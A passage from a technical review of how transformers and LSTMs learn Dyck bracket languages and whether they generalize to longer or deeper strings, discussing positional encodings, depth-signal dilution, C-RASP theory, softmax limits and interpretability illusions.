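The LSTM scored below 80% on three languages, Dyck-(32, 15), Dyck-(128, 10) and Dyck-(128, 15). These are the only three whose stacks need more than 50 bits, and the largest LSTM tested had a width of 50. This suggests that the trained LSTM stored roughly one bit per number in its state, although nothing in its design requires this. It scored low on validation strings as well as longer ones, so the cause was the size of the stack, not the length of the string.

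On Dyck-(8, 10), which requires at least 30 bits of memory, the LSTM needed width 40 to exceed 90% on the longer strings and width 50 to exceed 95%. The two-layer transformer needed widths of 20 and 30. Yao and colleagues take this as confirmation that transformers need less memory, but they count only the numbers at a single position. At position 1,400, a transformer layer of width 30 can draw on 42,000 numbers from the string so far, while the LSTM has only its current state.

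### What the averages can hide

At least half of every test string lies at positions that occurred in training. Attention is causal, and none of the three encodings depends on the total length, so the predictions for the first 700 symbols of a long string are the same as if the string ended there. If the test lengths were spread evenly from 701 to 1,400, two thirds of all test symbols would be in the first 700 positions. A network that was perfect up to position 700 and wrong on every closing bracket after that would still score about 67%. A network that was perfect up to position 700 and scored 94% overall would be right on only 82% of the later closing brackets.

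Plotting accuracy against position would give much better evidence about the cause than one average over the whole test set, which cannot distinguish the patterns that different causes should produce. If the cause is untrained position vectors, accuracy should drop sharply at position 701. If it is the sine and cosine values, the errors should depend on which pairs the network relies on, and so may begin well after 700. If it is dilution of the depth signal, accuracy should decline gradually, starting wherever neighbouring depths become too close to separate.

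This is also a weak test of dilution. The gap between neighbouring depths shrinks 35-fold between positions 20 and 700, within the training range, and a network with near-perfect validation accuracy already handles that. Going on to 1,400 only halves the gap once more. The scalar networks' success therefore shows that one more halving did little harm, but not how they would do on strings ten times as long.

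The failure of the other two encodings also doesn't show that their networks computed depth wrongly. The rule for choosing a closing bracket is the same at position 900 as at position 300, but the position input changed. A network with a sound method for finding the top of the stack would fail too if that method received a meaningless position vector. The near-perfect validation scores are equally compatible with a sound method and one that works only on the first 700 positions.

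The experiment did not test depth generalization, because every language had the same depth bound in training and testing. The longer strings returned to depth 10 more often but never went beyond it. The counting network as written, which breaks after depth 12, would score the same on this test as a network that handled any depth.

### Changing the positions and keeping the brackets

Changing the position numbers without changing the strings tests the explanation more directly. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers with sine and cosine encoding on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of 100 symbols. The networks had to output the complete stack after every symbol, choosing among 31 possible stacks. The best two-layer networks reached 100% on new strings of the same length, but the networks failed on longer strings.

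Liu and colleagues then shifted the position numbers by random amounts during training, which exposed the networks to high position numbers without using longer strings. This greatly improved accuracy on longer strings, and they concluded that unseen positions were a main cause of the failure. The shift adds no information about brackets, so the gain supports the explanation that Yao and colleagues gave for their own networks.

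Besides the position input, normalization matters, as Zsámboki and colleagues showed for networks that all used rotary encoding.

Altabaa and colleagues made the broadest comparison of encodings on brackets. They trained on strings of 8 to 32 bracket pairs and tested on up to 256 pairs. They compared nine encoding schemes, two of which had no explicit encoding, at three network sizes, with five runs of each combination. Most of the schemes are relative, meaning that they represent the gap between two positions rather than the positions themselves. The largest gap grew from 64 in training to 512 in testing.

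| Relative encoding | How it represents a gap | What happens past the training gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Turns queries and keys, so their match depends on the gap | Slow rotations reach angles that never occurred in training |
| T5 bias | Adds a learned number for each range of gaps, up to 128 | The number for the widest range has had no training |
| Shaw | Uses a learned vector for each gap, with all gaps of 16 or more sharing one | Nothing new, but distant positions all look equally far away |
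| ALiBi | Subtracts a fixed penalty that grows with the gap | The penalty keeps growing |

ALiBi was designed for testing on longer text than in training, but its distance penalty interferes with counting. With the usual settings, the mildest penalty on any head lowers the attention score by 1 for every 256 positions of distance. At a distance of 64, a symbol gets 78% of the weight it would get with no penalty, so that head can come close to the even average that the counting network needs. At a distance of 512 it gets 14%, so an opener that has stayed open for 512 symbols adds much less to the depth count than a recent one.

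None of the 27 combinations of encoding and size solved strings with a depth bound of 4 all the way to 256 pairs, with either one or two bracket types. In a separate experiment, Altabaa and colleagues trained rotary networks on strings of 256 pairs, and these solved new strings of that length. The failure therefore came from the step from short training strings to long test strings, not from the length itself.

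These results don't contradict the scalar encoding's success, because it was not among the nine schemes tested. The test strings were also eight times the training length instead of twice, and the scoring was much stricter. A string counted as correct only if the network gave exactly the right set of legal next symbols at all 513 points in a 256-pair string, and a network had to get 90% of strings right. If errors were independent, a network could make only about one wrong prediction in 4,900 and still meet that standard.

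The Shaw encoding's failure is the most informative, because it shows that unseen positions cannot explain every length failure on brackets. The encoding uses one vector for all gaps of 16 or more. Training strings contain many such gaps, so that vector is well trained, and longer strings bring no unfamiliar position input. The networks still did not reach the standard at 256 pairs. Dilution may be one cause. Another possible cause is that the encoding gives a head no direct way to tell which of two openers at the same depth came later when both are more than 16 positions back, and long strings contain many more such cases.

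## One bracket type and no positional encoding

The Shaw networks failed on long strings even though their position input never became unfamiliar. The two likely remaining causes are the shrinking depth signal and the search for the right opener among many. Using a single bracket type removes the search, because all closers are alike and the network needs only the depth. Dyck-1 is the set of balanced strings of `(` and `)` with no limit on depth. An opener is always legal, a closer is legal when the depth d is at least 1, and the string may end when d is 0. The network therefore only has to tell whether d is zero.

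### Counting with an even average

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, constructed a one-layer transformer that recognizes balanced strings of one bracket type without positional encoding. It stores the output of the counting network's uniform head, d/i, in one slot and −d/i in another. A ReLU then sets whichever is negative to zero. If the second slot is ever above zero, closers have outnumbered openers and the string is invalid. Otherwise, the string is balanced if both slots are zero at the end.

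The same design handles Shuffle-k, in which k bracket types must each balance separately but may cross, so `([)]` is allowed. The network keeps one pair of slots per type and doesn't need to find the top of a stack. Because it reads only signs, it works on strings of length up to exponential in the number of bits per value.

This is harder for a trained network, which has to separate 0 from 1/i with a nonzero threshold. In strings of up to 50 symbols, the smallest positive average is 1/49, so any threshold between 0 and 0.0204 gets every training string right. A network with its threshold at the midpoint, 0.0102, would read depth 1 as depth 0 from position 99 on. Since every balanced string is at depth 1 just before its last closer, this network would be perfect up to about twice the training length and wrong on every longer balanced string.

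### Results by length

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers, with at most four layers and a width of at most 32, on 10,000 strings per language. The training strings had up to 50 symbols for Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2, and apparently up to 100 for the larger shuffles. At each step the network had to mark each possible next symbol as legal or illegal, and a string counted as correct only if every mark was right. The figures are means over the five best hyperparameter settings, so they reflect achievable performance more than typical performance.

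All the networks in the table scored 100% at the training lengths. The table gives the percentage of strings they got right in the next two length bins, each 50 symbols wide.

| Language | No encoding, first bin | No encoding, second bin | Absolute encoding, first bin | Absolute encoding, second bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 100 | 93.0 | 85.2 | 63.3 |
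| Shuffle-4 | 100 | 98.8 | 46.6 | 20.8 |
| Shuffle-6 | 99.9 | 94.0 | 50.4 | 16.6 |

Relative encoding did even worse on Shuffle-2, with 51.6% and then 3.8%. The researchers attribute the encoded networks' failures to position inputs at test time that never occurred in training. Networks without encodings get order information only from the causal mask, so they cannot fail this way.

Dyck-1 networks without positional encodings stayed perfect up to length 150. If they used a threshold, it must have been below 1/149, in the bottom third of the range that training allowed. The training data didn't require a value that low. The 93% on Shuffle-2 could come from thresholds that were slightly too high. Accuracy would then drop sharply at some length, but the 93% is an average over a bin of 50 lengths and five networks, so it can't show such a drop.

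### What the trained heads compute

For Shuffle-2, the researchers examined the smallest network that generalized well, with a width of 8. Its attention weights were nearly uniform, and the value vectors for an opener and its closer had opposite signs and similar sizes. The entries of the attention output correlated at about 0.99 with the depth-to-position ratio of each bracket type. The network had therefore learned the averaged depth signal without being explicitly trained to count.

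The network was chosen because it succeeded, so it is little evidence about the ones that failed, and a correlation does not prove that the later parts of the network use the signal. The language Reset-Dyck-1 gives another kind of support, because there the even average predicts an error. In this language, the symbol `#` cancels everything before it, and only the brackets after it must balance. A single layer without positional encodings cannot do this, because the weight it gives to `#` does not depend on which symbols came earlier, so moving `#` within the string leaves the final output unchanged. One-layer networks got 45.1% of strings right at the training lengths. Two-layer networks got 100% right at those lengths and 99.2% on longer strings.

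### A ceiling on depth

Limiting the depth of Dyck-1 makes it much harder for a transformer, although it makes it easier for a machine with finite memory. In Dyck-(1, D), an opening bracket is illegal at depth D, so the network must recognize that exact depth as well as distinguish zero from nonzero depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on five such languages. Training strings had up to 100 symbols and the longer test strings up to 200, except for a bound of 1, where the limits were 50 and 100.

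| Depth bound D | No encoding, training lengths | No encoding, longer | With encoding, training lengths | With encoding, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 74.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 16.2 | 4.2 | 80.9 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 36.9 | 15.6 | 90.2 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.5 |

LSTMs scored 100% in every case. The transformers succeeded at D = 1, but this doesn't require counting, because the only legal strings are repetitions of `()` and the last symbol determines what may follow.

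With encodings, accuracy at the training lengths rises with the depth bound, which may be because strings reach a higher bound less often. Under the coin-flip generator, a string takes 144 symbols on average to reach depth 12. If these strings came from a similar process, most would never reach that depth, and a network that treated the language as plain Dyck-1 would get them right. The high accuracy at D = 12 would then be weak evidence that the network learned the bound.

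The researchers proved that some errors are unavoidable without positional encodings. Suppose a string starts with D openers. Because these symbols are all the same, any weighted average of their values is also the same, whatever the attention weights. The output after the last opener is therefore identical to the output after the first, even though another opener is legal after the first and illegal after the last. Adding layers doesn't help, because each layer also receives identical vectors.

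This proof accounts for only part of the failure. Under the coin-flip generator, half of all strings start with two openers, but only one in 2,048 starts with twelve. A network whose only problem was the opening run could therefore score about 50% at D = 2 and nearly 100% at D = 12, far above the 7.8% and 16.5% observed. A more general problem is that the same average corresponds to different depths at different positions, so the network also needs the position to detect a ceiling.

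### Position from a start token

A start token supplies it, as it can in the counting network. An even average at position i now runs over i + 1 symbols, so the start token's weight is 1/(i + 1), which falls steadily as the string grows. The run of openers is no longer ambiguous:

| String so far | Average depth signal, no start token | Average depth signal, with start token | Weight on the start token |
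|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| `((` | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| `(((` | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| `((((` | 1 | 4/5 | 1/5 |

The causal mask is essential here. If every position could attend to the whole string, the start token would have the same weight everywhere.

The start token also turns the ceiling into a question about a sign. An opener is legal when d is less than D, which is the same as

(D − ½ − d) / (i + 1) > 0,

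and the left side is a fixed combination of the depth signal and the start token's weight. A closer is legal when (d − ½)/(i + 1) is positive. Neither sign depends on i, so the correct threshold is exactly zero at every length. What shrinks is the margin, which is 0.0098 at position 50 and 0.0010 at position 500.

Hayakawa and Sato (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers*, proved that a transformer with a causal mask and a start token can handle many bracket types and unlimited depth without positional encoding. Their network for predicting the next bracket has three layers, and its width grows only with log k. The first layer turns the start token's weight into an angle φ(i) and stores its cosine and sine, which the network uses in place of a positional encoding. The second layer counts depth. The third uses a depth-matching head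 to retrieve the bracket type needed for the next closer. A version that classifies whole strings has five layers because it also computes d + 1, which lets a closer find its opener one level up, and then checks that no earlier position broke a rule.

They also found that one layer can mark the first position without a start token, by creating a signal that is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. This requires that the string's first two symbols differ and that the symbols' vectors have equal length in some part of the embedding. It works because an average of equally long vectors that are not all the same is shorter than any one of them, so only the first position keeps its full length. From this they derived a recognizer that, for k bracket types, is right with probability at least 1 − 1/k. For one bracket type that guarantee is zero, which agrees with the impossibility proof for strings that begin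 with a run of openers.

Their experiments used eight types. They trained on strings of up to 700 symbols, following Yao and colleagues, and tested on lengths of 701 to 840. The score was the average share of closing-bracket probability that a network gave to the correct type. Networks with positional encoding scored higher at the training lengths, but their scores dropped markedly on longer strings, while the scores of networks without it dropped only slightly. Removing the start token made no noticeable difference, as one would expect with eight types, since only about one string in sixteen begins with the same opener twice.

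The test covers only a small step, from position 700 to 840, which shrinks the depth signal by a sixth. If the lengths were spread evenly, only about 9% of the test symbols would lie past position 700, so average accuracy could be high even if the error rate on those symbols were also high. The proofs assume numbers of unlimited precision, sometimes very large ones, and Hayakawa and Sato leave open whether ordinary floating-point numbers would be enough.

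### A theory of which languages generalize

Even if a suitable network exists, training on short strings may not find it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, addressed this with an idealized learner. For each maximum length n, the learner picks a transformer that gives the right answer on every string up to length n/2 and has nearly the lowest possible penalty. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, and the sizes of the weights, but not the width. They proved that for a certain class of languages, once n is large enough, the chosen transformer is right on all strings up to length n.

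The argument is by elimination. The penalty keeps the learner within a finite set of algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training strings reach that length. After finitely many steps, only correct algorithms remain.

The class includes every language that a program in C-RASP can recognize. C-RASP is a small formal language for describing what transformers compute. A program labels each position with true or false, counts how many positions so far are true, and compares sums of such counts. The program for Dyck-1 counts openers and closers, marks a violation at each position where closers outnumber openers so far, and accepts if there are no violations and the final counts are equal. On `())(` the final counts are equal, but position 3 is a violation, so the program rejects the string.

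For a bounded depth, the program needs one more comparison. With a bound of 4, the version in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) checks at every position that openers minus closers is at least 0 and at most 4. Neither program uses positional information, so the theory predicts length generalization for one-type brackets at any depth bound, even with no positional encoding.

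The translation into a transformer uses the start token to turn a count c into c/(i + 1), as in the averages above. A comparison becomes a test of whether the difference of two such numbers is at least zero. Huang and colleagues let the feed-forward layer use an exact step function for this test, with inputs of unlimited precision. Under these assumptions, dilution does no harm, however small the margin gets. Ordinary feed-forward layers use a ramp of finite slope instead of a step, so the theory assumes away the main difficulty that a trained counting network faces.

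### Several bracket types

C-RASP is still enough when there are several bracket types and the depth is bounded by D. For each type and each level from 1 to D, a program can count the openers that raise the depth to that level and the closers that lower it from that level. Openers and closers at any one level strictly alternate, so the string is well matched if, whenever the depth is below a level, each type has as many closers as openers at that level. The type on top of the stack is the one whose two counts at the current depth differ by one. In `([()][])`, after position 7, level 1 has one round opener and no round closer, so a round closer must come next.

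Dyck-(2, 3) needs six pairs of counts, Dyck-(8, 10) needs 80 and Dyck-(20, 10) needs 200. The theory thus predicts that a network with separate counters for each level can generalize in length on all of these. Such a network has no counters for level D + 1, so it would generalize perfectly to longer strings but fail at the first unseen depth.

Without a depth bound, the prediction reverses for two or more types. Huang and colleagues proved that in any network of their class, the second half of a string depends on the first half only through about log N bits, where N is the length of each half. If a string has N openers of two types followed by N closers, the correct order of the closers depends on every opener. That takes N bits, so no such network can be right at all lengths. The construction by Hayakawa and Sato is not subject to this limit because its attention scores become more precise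 as the string grows, which the theory does not allow.

### Tests from length 50 to 150 and to 500

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 of the finite-memory languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues had assembled, none of which has more than one bracket type. They found programs for 13 and proved that none exists for the other four. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols, and the networks for the 13 languages succeeded at lengths 101 to 150. These 13 include the depth-bounded bracket languages, whose programs use no positions, so networks without positional encodings succeed on them too. In the 2020 experiments, similar networks got at most 15.6% of the longer strings right for depth bounds of 2 and above.

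The start symbol is the obvious explanation for the change, though training differed in other ways. The networks with learned position vectors were trained with each string at a random offset, so every vector got some training. The researchers also chose network settings that did well up to length 100, so only the last test range measures generalization to lengths that did not influence that choice.

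*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) went further in both theory and string length. It proved that the finite-memory languages C-RASP can express are exactly those built from one-type, depth-bounded bracket languages by feeding one machine's states into the next and combining the results with "and", "or" and "not". These bracket languages are therefore the building blocks of the finite-memory languages on which transformers are predicted to generalize.

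In their experiments, networks with no positional encoding were trained on strings of up to 50 symbols to output the machine's state after each symbol, which for a bracket language is the depth. A separator followed every bracket, and the network gave its output only at the separators, so it could not read the latest bracket from the position where it gave its output. For the class that contains the bracket languages, accuracy stayed near-perfect well beyond the training lengths, in tests on strings of up to 500 symbols. Training on ten times as much data did not change the pattern.

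A small change to a bracket language can take it out of this class. One of their examples consists of strings made only of `()` and `(())` placed side by side. Another opener is legal after `(` but not after `(()`, although the depth is 1 in both cases. To tell the cases apart by counting, a program would need a running total of the finished blocks that contained an inner pair, but it cannot keep one because both kinds of block end with the same closer. In a companion language made of `()` and `))((`, the two blocks end in different symbols, so the program can keep the total. Yang, Veseli and colleagues report that the two languages differ sharply in length generalization. Full Dyck-(1, 2) is easier than the language of `()` and `(())` because an opener is legal after both `(` and `(()`.

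These results seem to contradict those of Altabaa and colleagues, whose networks failed with a depth bound of 4 on strings of 256 pairs, with or without explicit encodings. How the networks were selected probably explains much of the difference. Altabaa and colleagues ran each combination five times. Yang, Veseli and colleagues tried at least 54 combinations of settings per language and kept the one that did best on the longest test strings. They then trained from up to 1,000 random starting points until they had five networks that were perfect at the training lengths. Their main results show the best of the five, though the averages over all five follow the same trend. Their experiments show that training can find a counting solution that works up to length 500, but they don't measure how often an ordinary training run finds one.

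A second disagreement is with Li and Cotterell, who proved that networks with a fixed number of bits cannot recognize even Dyck-(1, 2). Their theory assumes that the precision of attention is fixed, whereas C-RASP corresponds to networks in which it grows as log n bits. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that a fixed number of bits leaves only the part of C-RASP that adds counts and never subtracts them, which rules out subtracting the number of closers from the number of openers.

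The experimental findings conflict too. Yang, Veseli and colleagues suggest that earlier tests by Li and Cotterell gave worse results because they included only three languages of the relevant kind and trained the networks to classify whole strings as valid or invalid. Training a network to name the state after each symbol instead gives it a signal about depth at every position.

### How long the training strings must be

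The theory predicts success once the training strings are long enough, but it does not specify that length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that once programs may count the results of other counts, as the bracket program for depth 4 does, no algorithm can compute from a program's size a training length that is always enough. Their proof turns systems of polynomial equations into C-RASP programs that accept some string exactly when the equations have a whole-number solution, and no algorithm can decide in general whether they do. The result concerns the whole class of such programs, but a sufficient length still exists for any single bracket language.

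*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives formulas for a sufficient training length in networks of one or two layers. In the one-layer result with finite precision, this length grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error in the output. The bound is of little use for brackets because the average at position 500 differs by only about 1/500 between depths 0 and 1. An ε of that size makes 1/ε² equal to 250,000, before any of the other factors. The bound is an upper limit on the training length needed, and the experiments succeeded with far shorter training strings.

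We also can't infer from a program's existence how much data a network needs. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, discuss strings that contain an even number of a's, up to k. C-RASP can express this language for any k, yet networks fail to generalize on it at k = 50. They attribute the failure to the size of the shortest program, which grows in proportion to k, and the number of training strings that may be necessary, which grows exponentially with program size. Their bounds do not cover the bracket programs, which subtract counts and nest them. But brackets with many types may pose a similar problem, since the program with separate counters per level needs 200 pairs of counts for Dyck-(20, 10).

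### Averages that vary less

Removing positional encodings eliminates one source of unfamiliar inputs on longer strings, but averaging in attention heads remains another. If a head averages n unrelated values with variance v, its output has variance v/n. On longer strings, the outputs are therefore closer together, and the next layer receives smaller numbers than it did in training. This effect, called vanishing variance, applies to any head that spreads its attention widely, with or without positional encodings.

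In random Dyck-1 strings, typical depth grows roughly as the square root of the length, so the averaged depth signal d/i shrinks by a factor of about 3 when strings become ten times as long. If depth has a fixed bound, it cannot keep growing with length, and the signal shrinks by a factor of 10.

A weaker depth signal can do more harm in later attention layers than in feed-forward layers, because softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of weights. Suppose a head's scores are proportional to the depth signal, and at position 50 the correct candidate scores 5 points higher than each of the others. It then gets 148 times as much weight as each of them. At position 500 the difference is 0.5 points, so the ratio is only 1.6, and there are ten times as many other candidates.

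A network can restore the size of the attention output by normalizing it before the residual connection adds the original vector back, as the counting network does. But this helps little if the head also outputs something that does not shrink, such as the fraction of symbols that are openers. In long strings with bounded depth, that fraction stays close to a half, so the depth signal is almost as faint after normalization as before.

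## Trained to depth 10, tested to depth 20

In most of the experiments so far, the test strings were longer than the training strings but nested no deeper. Deeper strings require the network to represent depths that never occurred in training. Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers on Dyck-(20, 10), tested them on strings from Dyck-(20, 20), and then examined the attention heads to find the source of the errors.

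### Four test sets

The training set held 200,000 strings from the coin-flip generator. Each network had two layers with one attention head each, learned position vectors, and a vector of 32 numbers at each position. Of the six widths the researchers tried, 32 was the smallest that consistently scored above 99% on new strings like those in training. They trained three networks from different random starting points for 100,000 steps each, or about 64 passes through the data.

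The strings in each test set are new in a different way. A string's structure is the order of its opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types, so `([])[]` and `[()]()` have the same structure.

| Test set (20,000 strings each) | What is new | Length in symbols | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | Only the bracket types | Up to 30 | Perfect |
| Unseen structure, short | The order of openers and closers | Up to 32 | Near-perfect |
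| Unseen structure, long | The order of openers and closers | 33 to 512 | Near-perfect |
| Unseen depth | Nesting beyond the training bound | Up to 512 | About 75% |

The scores use the top-rank rule and count only closers at least 10 positions after their openers. Chance is 5%, and the networks still found the right opener for most brackets in the deeper strings.

The unseen structures are less novel than their name suggests. Sixteen pairs of brackets can nest in 35,357,670 ways, so almost any new string of moderate length has a structure that the training set lacks. Friedman and colleagues also sampled new strings from the training distribution without any filter, and the results were nearly identical to those on the long unseen structures. The near-perfect scores on unseen structures mean that the networks had not memorised strings, but only the last test set goes outside the training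 range.

### What the two heads do

The first layer's head attends broadly to all earlier tokens, and its value vectors for openers and closers lie on opposite sides of the plot. A head that computes the averaged depth signal needs both properties. The first layer's head puts extra weight on the start token, or on the first bracket in preliminary runs without a start token. Its value vectors also contain the position and the bracket type, which a depth counter doesn't need, so the network may use some other method alongside counting.

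The second layer's head gives most of its weight to the latest unmatched opener. The direction of its keys and queries depends on depth, much like the counting network's angle code, and their length increases with position. A longer key produces a larger dot product, so the later of two openers at the same depth scores higher. This increase in length plays the same role as the j/n term in the hand-built score.

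In plots of keys and queries from the deeper test strings, depths past 10 roughly continued the order of the shallower depths but lay closer together. A network that had memorised an unrelated code for each training depth would not be expected to place the new depths in order. The spacing resembles that of the arctan(d) code, whose angles also get closer together as depth grows.

### Errors two levels off

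One component of the keys and queries has opposite signs at odd and even depths. The depth after a position is odd exactly when the position is odd, and the right opener always has the same depth as the current position. A head that compares parities can therefore rule out half of all earlier positions. The network can get parity from its learned position vectors without counting brackets, and parity stays correct at depths that never occurred in training.

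Suppose the string so far is `([{([])`. The depth after position 7 is 3, and the next closer must be `}`.

| Opener | Position | Depth | Parity matches | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 1 | Yes | Open |
| [ | 2 | 2 | No | Open |
| { | 3 | 3 | Yes | Open, the right answer |
| ( | 4 | 4 | No | Closed |
| [ | 5 | 5 | Yes | Closed |

The remaining candidates are one opening bracket two levels too shallow and one two levels too deep. Friedman and colleagues found this pattern in wrong predictions on the depth test set. For the shallower targets, the bracket with the highest attention score was usually two levels above or below the correct one.

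Errors toward openers that are too deep probably have a different cause from errors toward openers that are too shallow. While the right opener is still open, every opener after it is deeper, so an opener two levels too shallow always comes earlier than the right one, while an opener two levels too deep can come earlier or later. The head's preference for later brackets favors a deeper opener that comes after the right one. If the score is the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, a wrong opener 20° away needs a key 6.4% longer than the right one's to win, but one 5° away needs a key only 0.4% longer. Crowded depths therefore lead to errors toward openers that are too deep. An error toward an earlier, shallower opener goes against the preference for later brackets, so it more likely comes from a misread depth, such as an averaged depth signal that is too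 faint at a late position.

Parity and recency can also produce some correct answers without any new depth codes. For example, a network could use one direction for all odd depths from 9 up and another for all even depths from 10 up. At depth 11, in a string that has never gone past depth 12, this network would still find the right opener, because any later openers are at depth 12, which has the wrong parity. It would fail if the string had reached depth 13 since the right opener, because the latest odd-depth opener would then be one that has already been closed. Success at depth 11 is therefore much better evidence of a real depth scale when the string has reached depth 13 since the right opener. Friedman and colleagues broke accuracy down by both the current depth and the deepest level so far, a comparison that can separate these two explanations.

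### Weight that leaks to other brackets

A head can rank the right opener first and still give most of its weight to others, because softmax never assigns exactly zero. To test the effect of this, Friedman and colleagues replaced the second layer's weights with hard attention, which they call one-hot attention. Accuracy did not change noticeably on the first three test sets. On deeper strings it rose slightly, mainly at the greatest depths and where the original head already ranked the right bracket first. Some of the original errors must therefore come from softmax spreading weight beyond the top-ranked bracket.

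A rough model shows why the gain was small. If the right opener scores g points higher than each of its rivals, it gets e^g times as much weight as each one. If the rest of the network simply adds up the weight on each bracket type, a wrong type outweighs the right one only when more than e^g rivals share it. That takes eight rivals of one type at a gap of 2 points, but only three at a gap of 1 point. Leakage does little harm until the gaps have nearly closed, and by then the top score is often on the wrong bracket, which one-hot attention can't correct.

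Softmax also becomes less sharp as the number of items grows. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024), Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved that if the scores in a head lie within a fixed range of width δ, no item out of n can get more than e^δ/n of the weight. They also proved that the range is bounded in any transformer with continuous layers and a finite set of possible input vectors. In Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, the average range over all heads was 5.7 points on a file of about 4,000 tokens. A head with that range can put at most about 7% of its weight on any one token.

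The experiment used a single attention head that had to report the class of the largest item in a set. Training sets had at most 16 items, and there were ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%.

| Items in the set | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary softmax (%) | 98.6 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Accuracy, sharpened softmax (%) | 98.6 | 94.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

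The second row uses an adaptive temperature, a correction that sharpens the weights when they are too evenly spread. It improved accuracy at every set size from 64 up, by a few points at most. The items' values are random numbers between 0 and 1, so the largest two get closer together as the set grows, and the head more often ranks the wrong one first. Veličković and colleagues therefore warn that pure one-hot attention would lower accuracy on this task. One-hot attention raised accuracy slightly in the bracket networks, but most of the errors remained, as they did with adaptive temperature on this task.

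Zsámboki and colleagues repeated the largest-item task with 100 networks and found that normalizing the head's output helped, especially on larger sets. Normalization restores the size of a diluted output but does not change the proportions of the blend, so it would not help where leaked weight has already given the wrong bracket type a majority.

The number of items can't be the whole cause of leakage in the bracket networks, because both training and test strings are at most 512 symbols long. The spacing between the depth codes certainly changes at greater depths. With 20 other items, a score gap of 6 points gives the right opener 95% of the weight, and a gap of 3 points gives it 50%.

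### A simplified copy that fails sooner

The study mainly tested a common way of interpreting networks, in which researchers reduce a network's internal vectors to a few dimensions, plot them, and infer the algorithm from the plot. This assumes that the network would behave the same way with the reduced vectors, so Friedman and colleagues built the reduced versions of the networks and ran them.

They collected the second layer's keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these vectors varied most. They then projected every key and query onto the top few directions, left the rest of the network unchanged, and compared its predictions with the original's. With only 4 of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on seen structures, but its predictions differed much more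 on unseen structures and depths.

Part of that gap is due to the test sets. The seen structures have at most 30 symbols, so each closer has few rival openers and a coarse depth code is enough. The long unseen structures are effectively ordinary training strings, so the copies' errors there come from the strings being harder, not unfamiliar. On the short unseen structures, the copies tended to choose an earlier position than the original did, usually by an even number of positions. This suggests that the copies kept the parity of depth but lost some information about which even or odd depth it was.

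The depth test set gives the clearest case of what the researchers call an interpretability illusion. A copy with 8 dimensions made errors much like the original's at shallower depths but did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. Someone who had studied only the copy would have concluded that the network's depth code ends at depth 10, the training limit. The copy probably failed because its directions came from strings with depths up to 10. A direction that mainly separates deeper levels varies little in those strings, so the method drops it. Fitting the directions on deeper strings too might close the gap, unless the important features also vary little there.

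The researchers repeated the error analysis with a network from another random start, and its copy also diverged more at deeper positions. Past depth 15, it was more likely than the original to attend to a position four levels too shallow.

Another simplification sorts keys and queries into clusters, 16 of each in one analysis, and replaces each vector with the center of its nearest cluster. Most query clusters corresponded to one depth, and the nearest key cluster usually had the same depth. This suggests that the head matches brackets by depth, though some clusters mixed depths two levels apart. The clustered copy is a lookup table that has to treat a query at depth 13 like some query from the training strings, so it can't show whether the original model has a rule for greater depths.

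One-hot attention has the opposite effect, making the network look slightly better at depth generalization than it is. The researchers did not derive it from training data, and it matches the hand-built algorithm, in which the head looks up exactly one bracket. Under both simplifications, the simplified network agreed with the original on familiar strings but differed on deeper ones. Friedman and colleagues found no such gap for deeper nesting in Java code.

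### What the 75% averages over

A string that reaches depth 20 spends much of its length at depths seen in training. By a random-walk calculation for the coin-flip generator, about four in ten closing brackets come at depths of 10 or less in strings from Dyck-(20, 20) that reach depth 10. The real share is probably higher, because the length cap removes the longest strings, which tend to be the deepest, and because closing brackets near the ceiling of 20 often come too soon after their opening brackets to count. If the networks made no errors at depths up to 10, an average accuracy of 75% would mean at most 57% at greater depths.

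The models made some errors at familiar depths, and a string's earlier history may be part of the reason. In *Learning the Dyck Language with Attention-based Seq2Seq Models*, Yu, Vu and Kuhn (2019) split one million bracket prefixes by the greatest depth each had reached, trained on the shallowest third of the range, and scored predictions of the next closing bracket by the prefix's current depth. Three of their four LSTM networks did worse even at shallow positions if the string had been deep earlier. The fourth, whose decoder could attend to all earlier positions, did not. A transformer can attend in the same way, but its first layer averages over the whole history, including the deep parts.

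It is also unclear whether the test set includes strings with a maximum depth of exactly 10. The paper's text gives the maximum as at least 10, but a table of examples gives it as strictly above the training bound of 10. If included, these strings make up roughly one in twelve by the same random-walk calculation. But they are short and contain only a few percent of the brackets, so leaving them out would lower the 75% by about one point.

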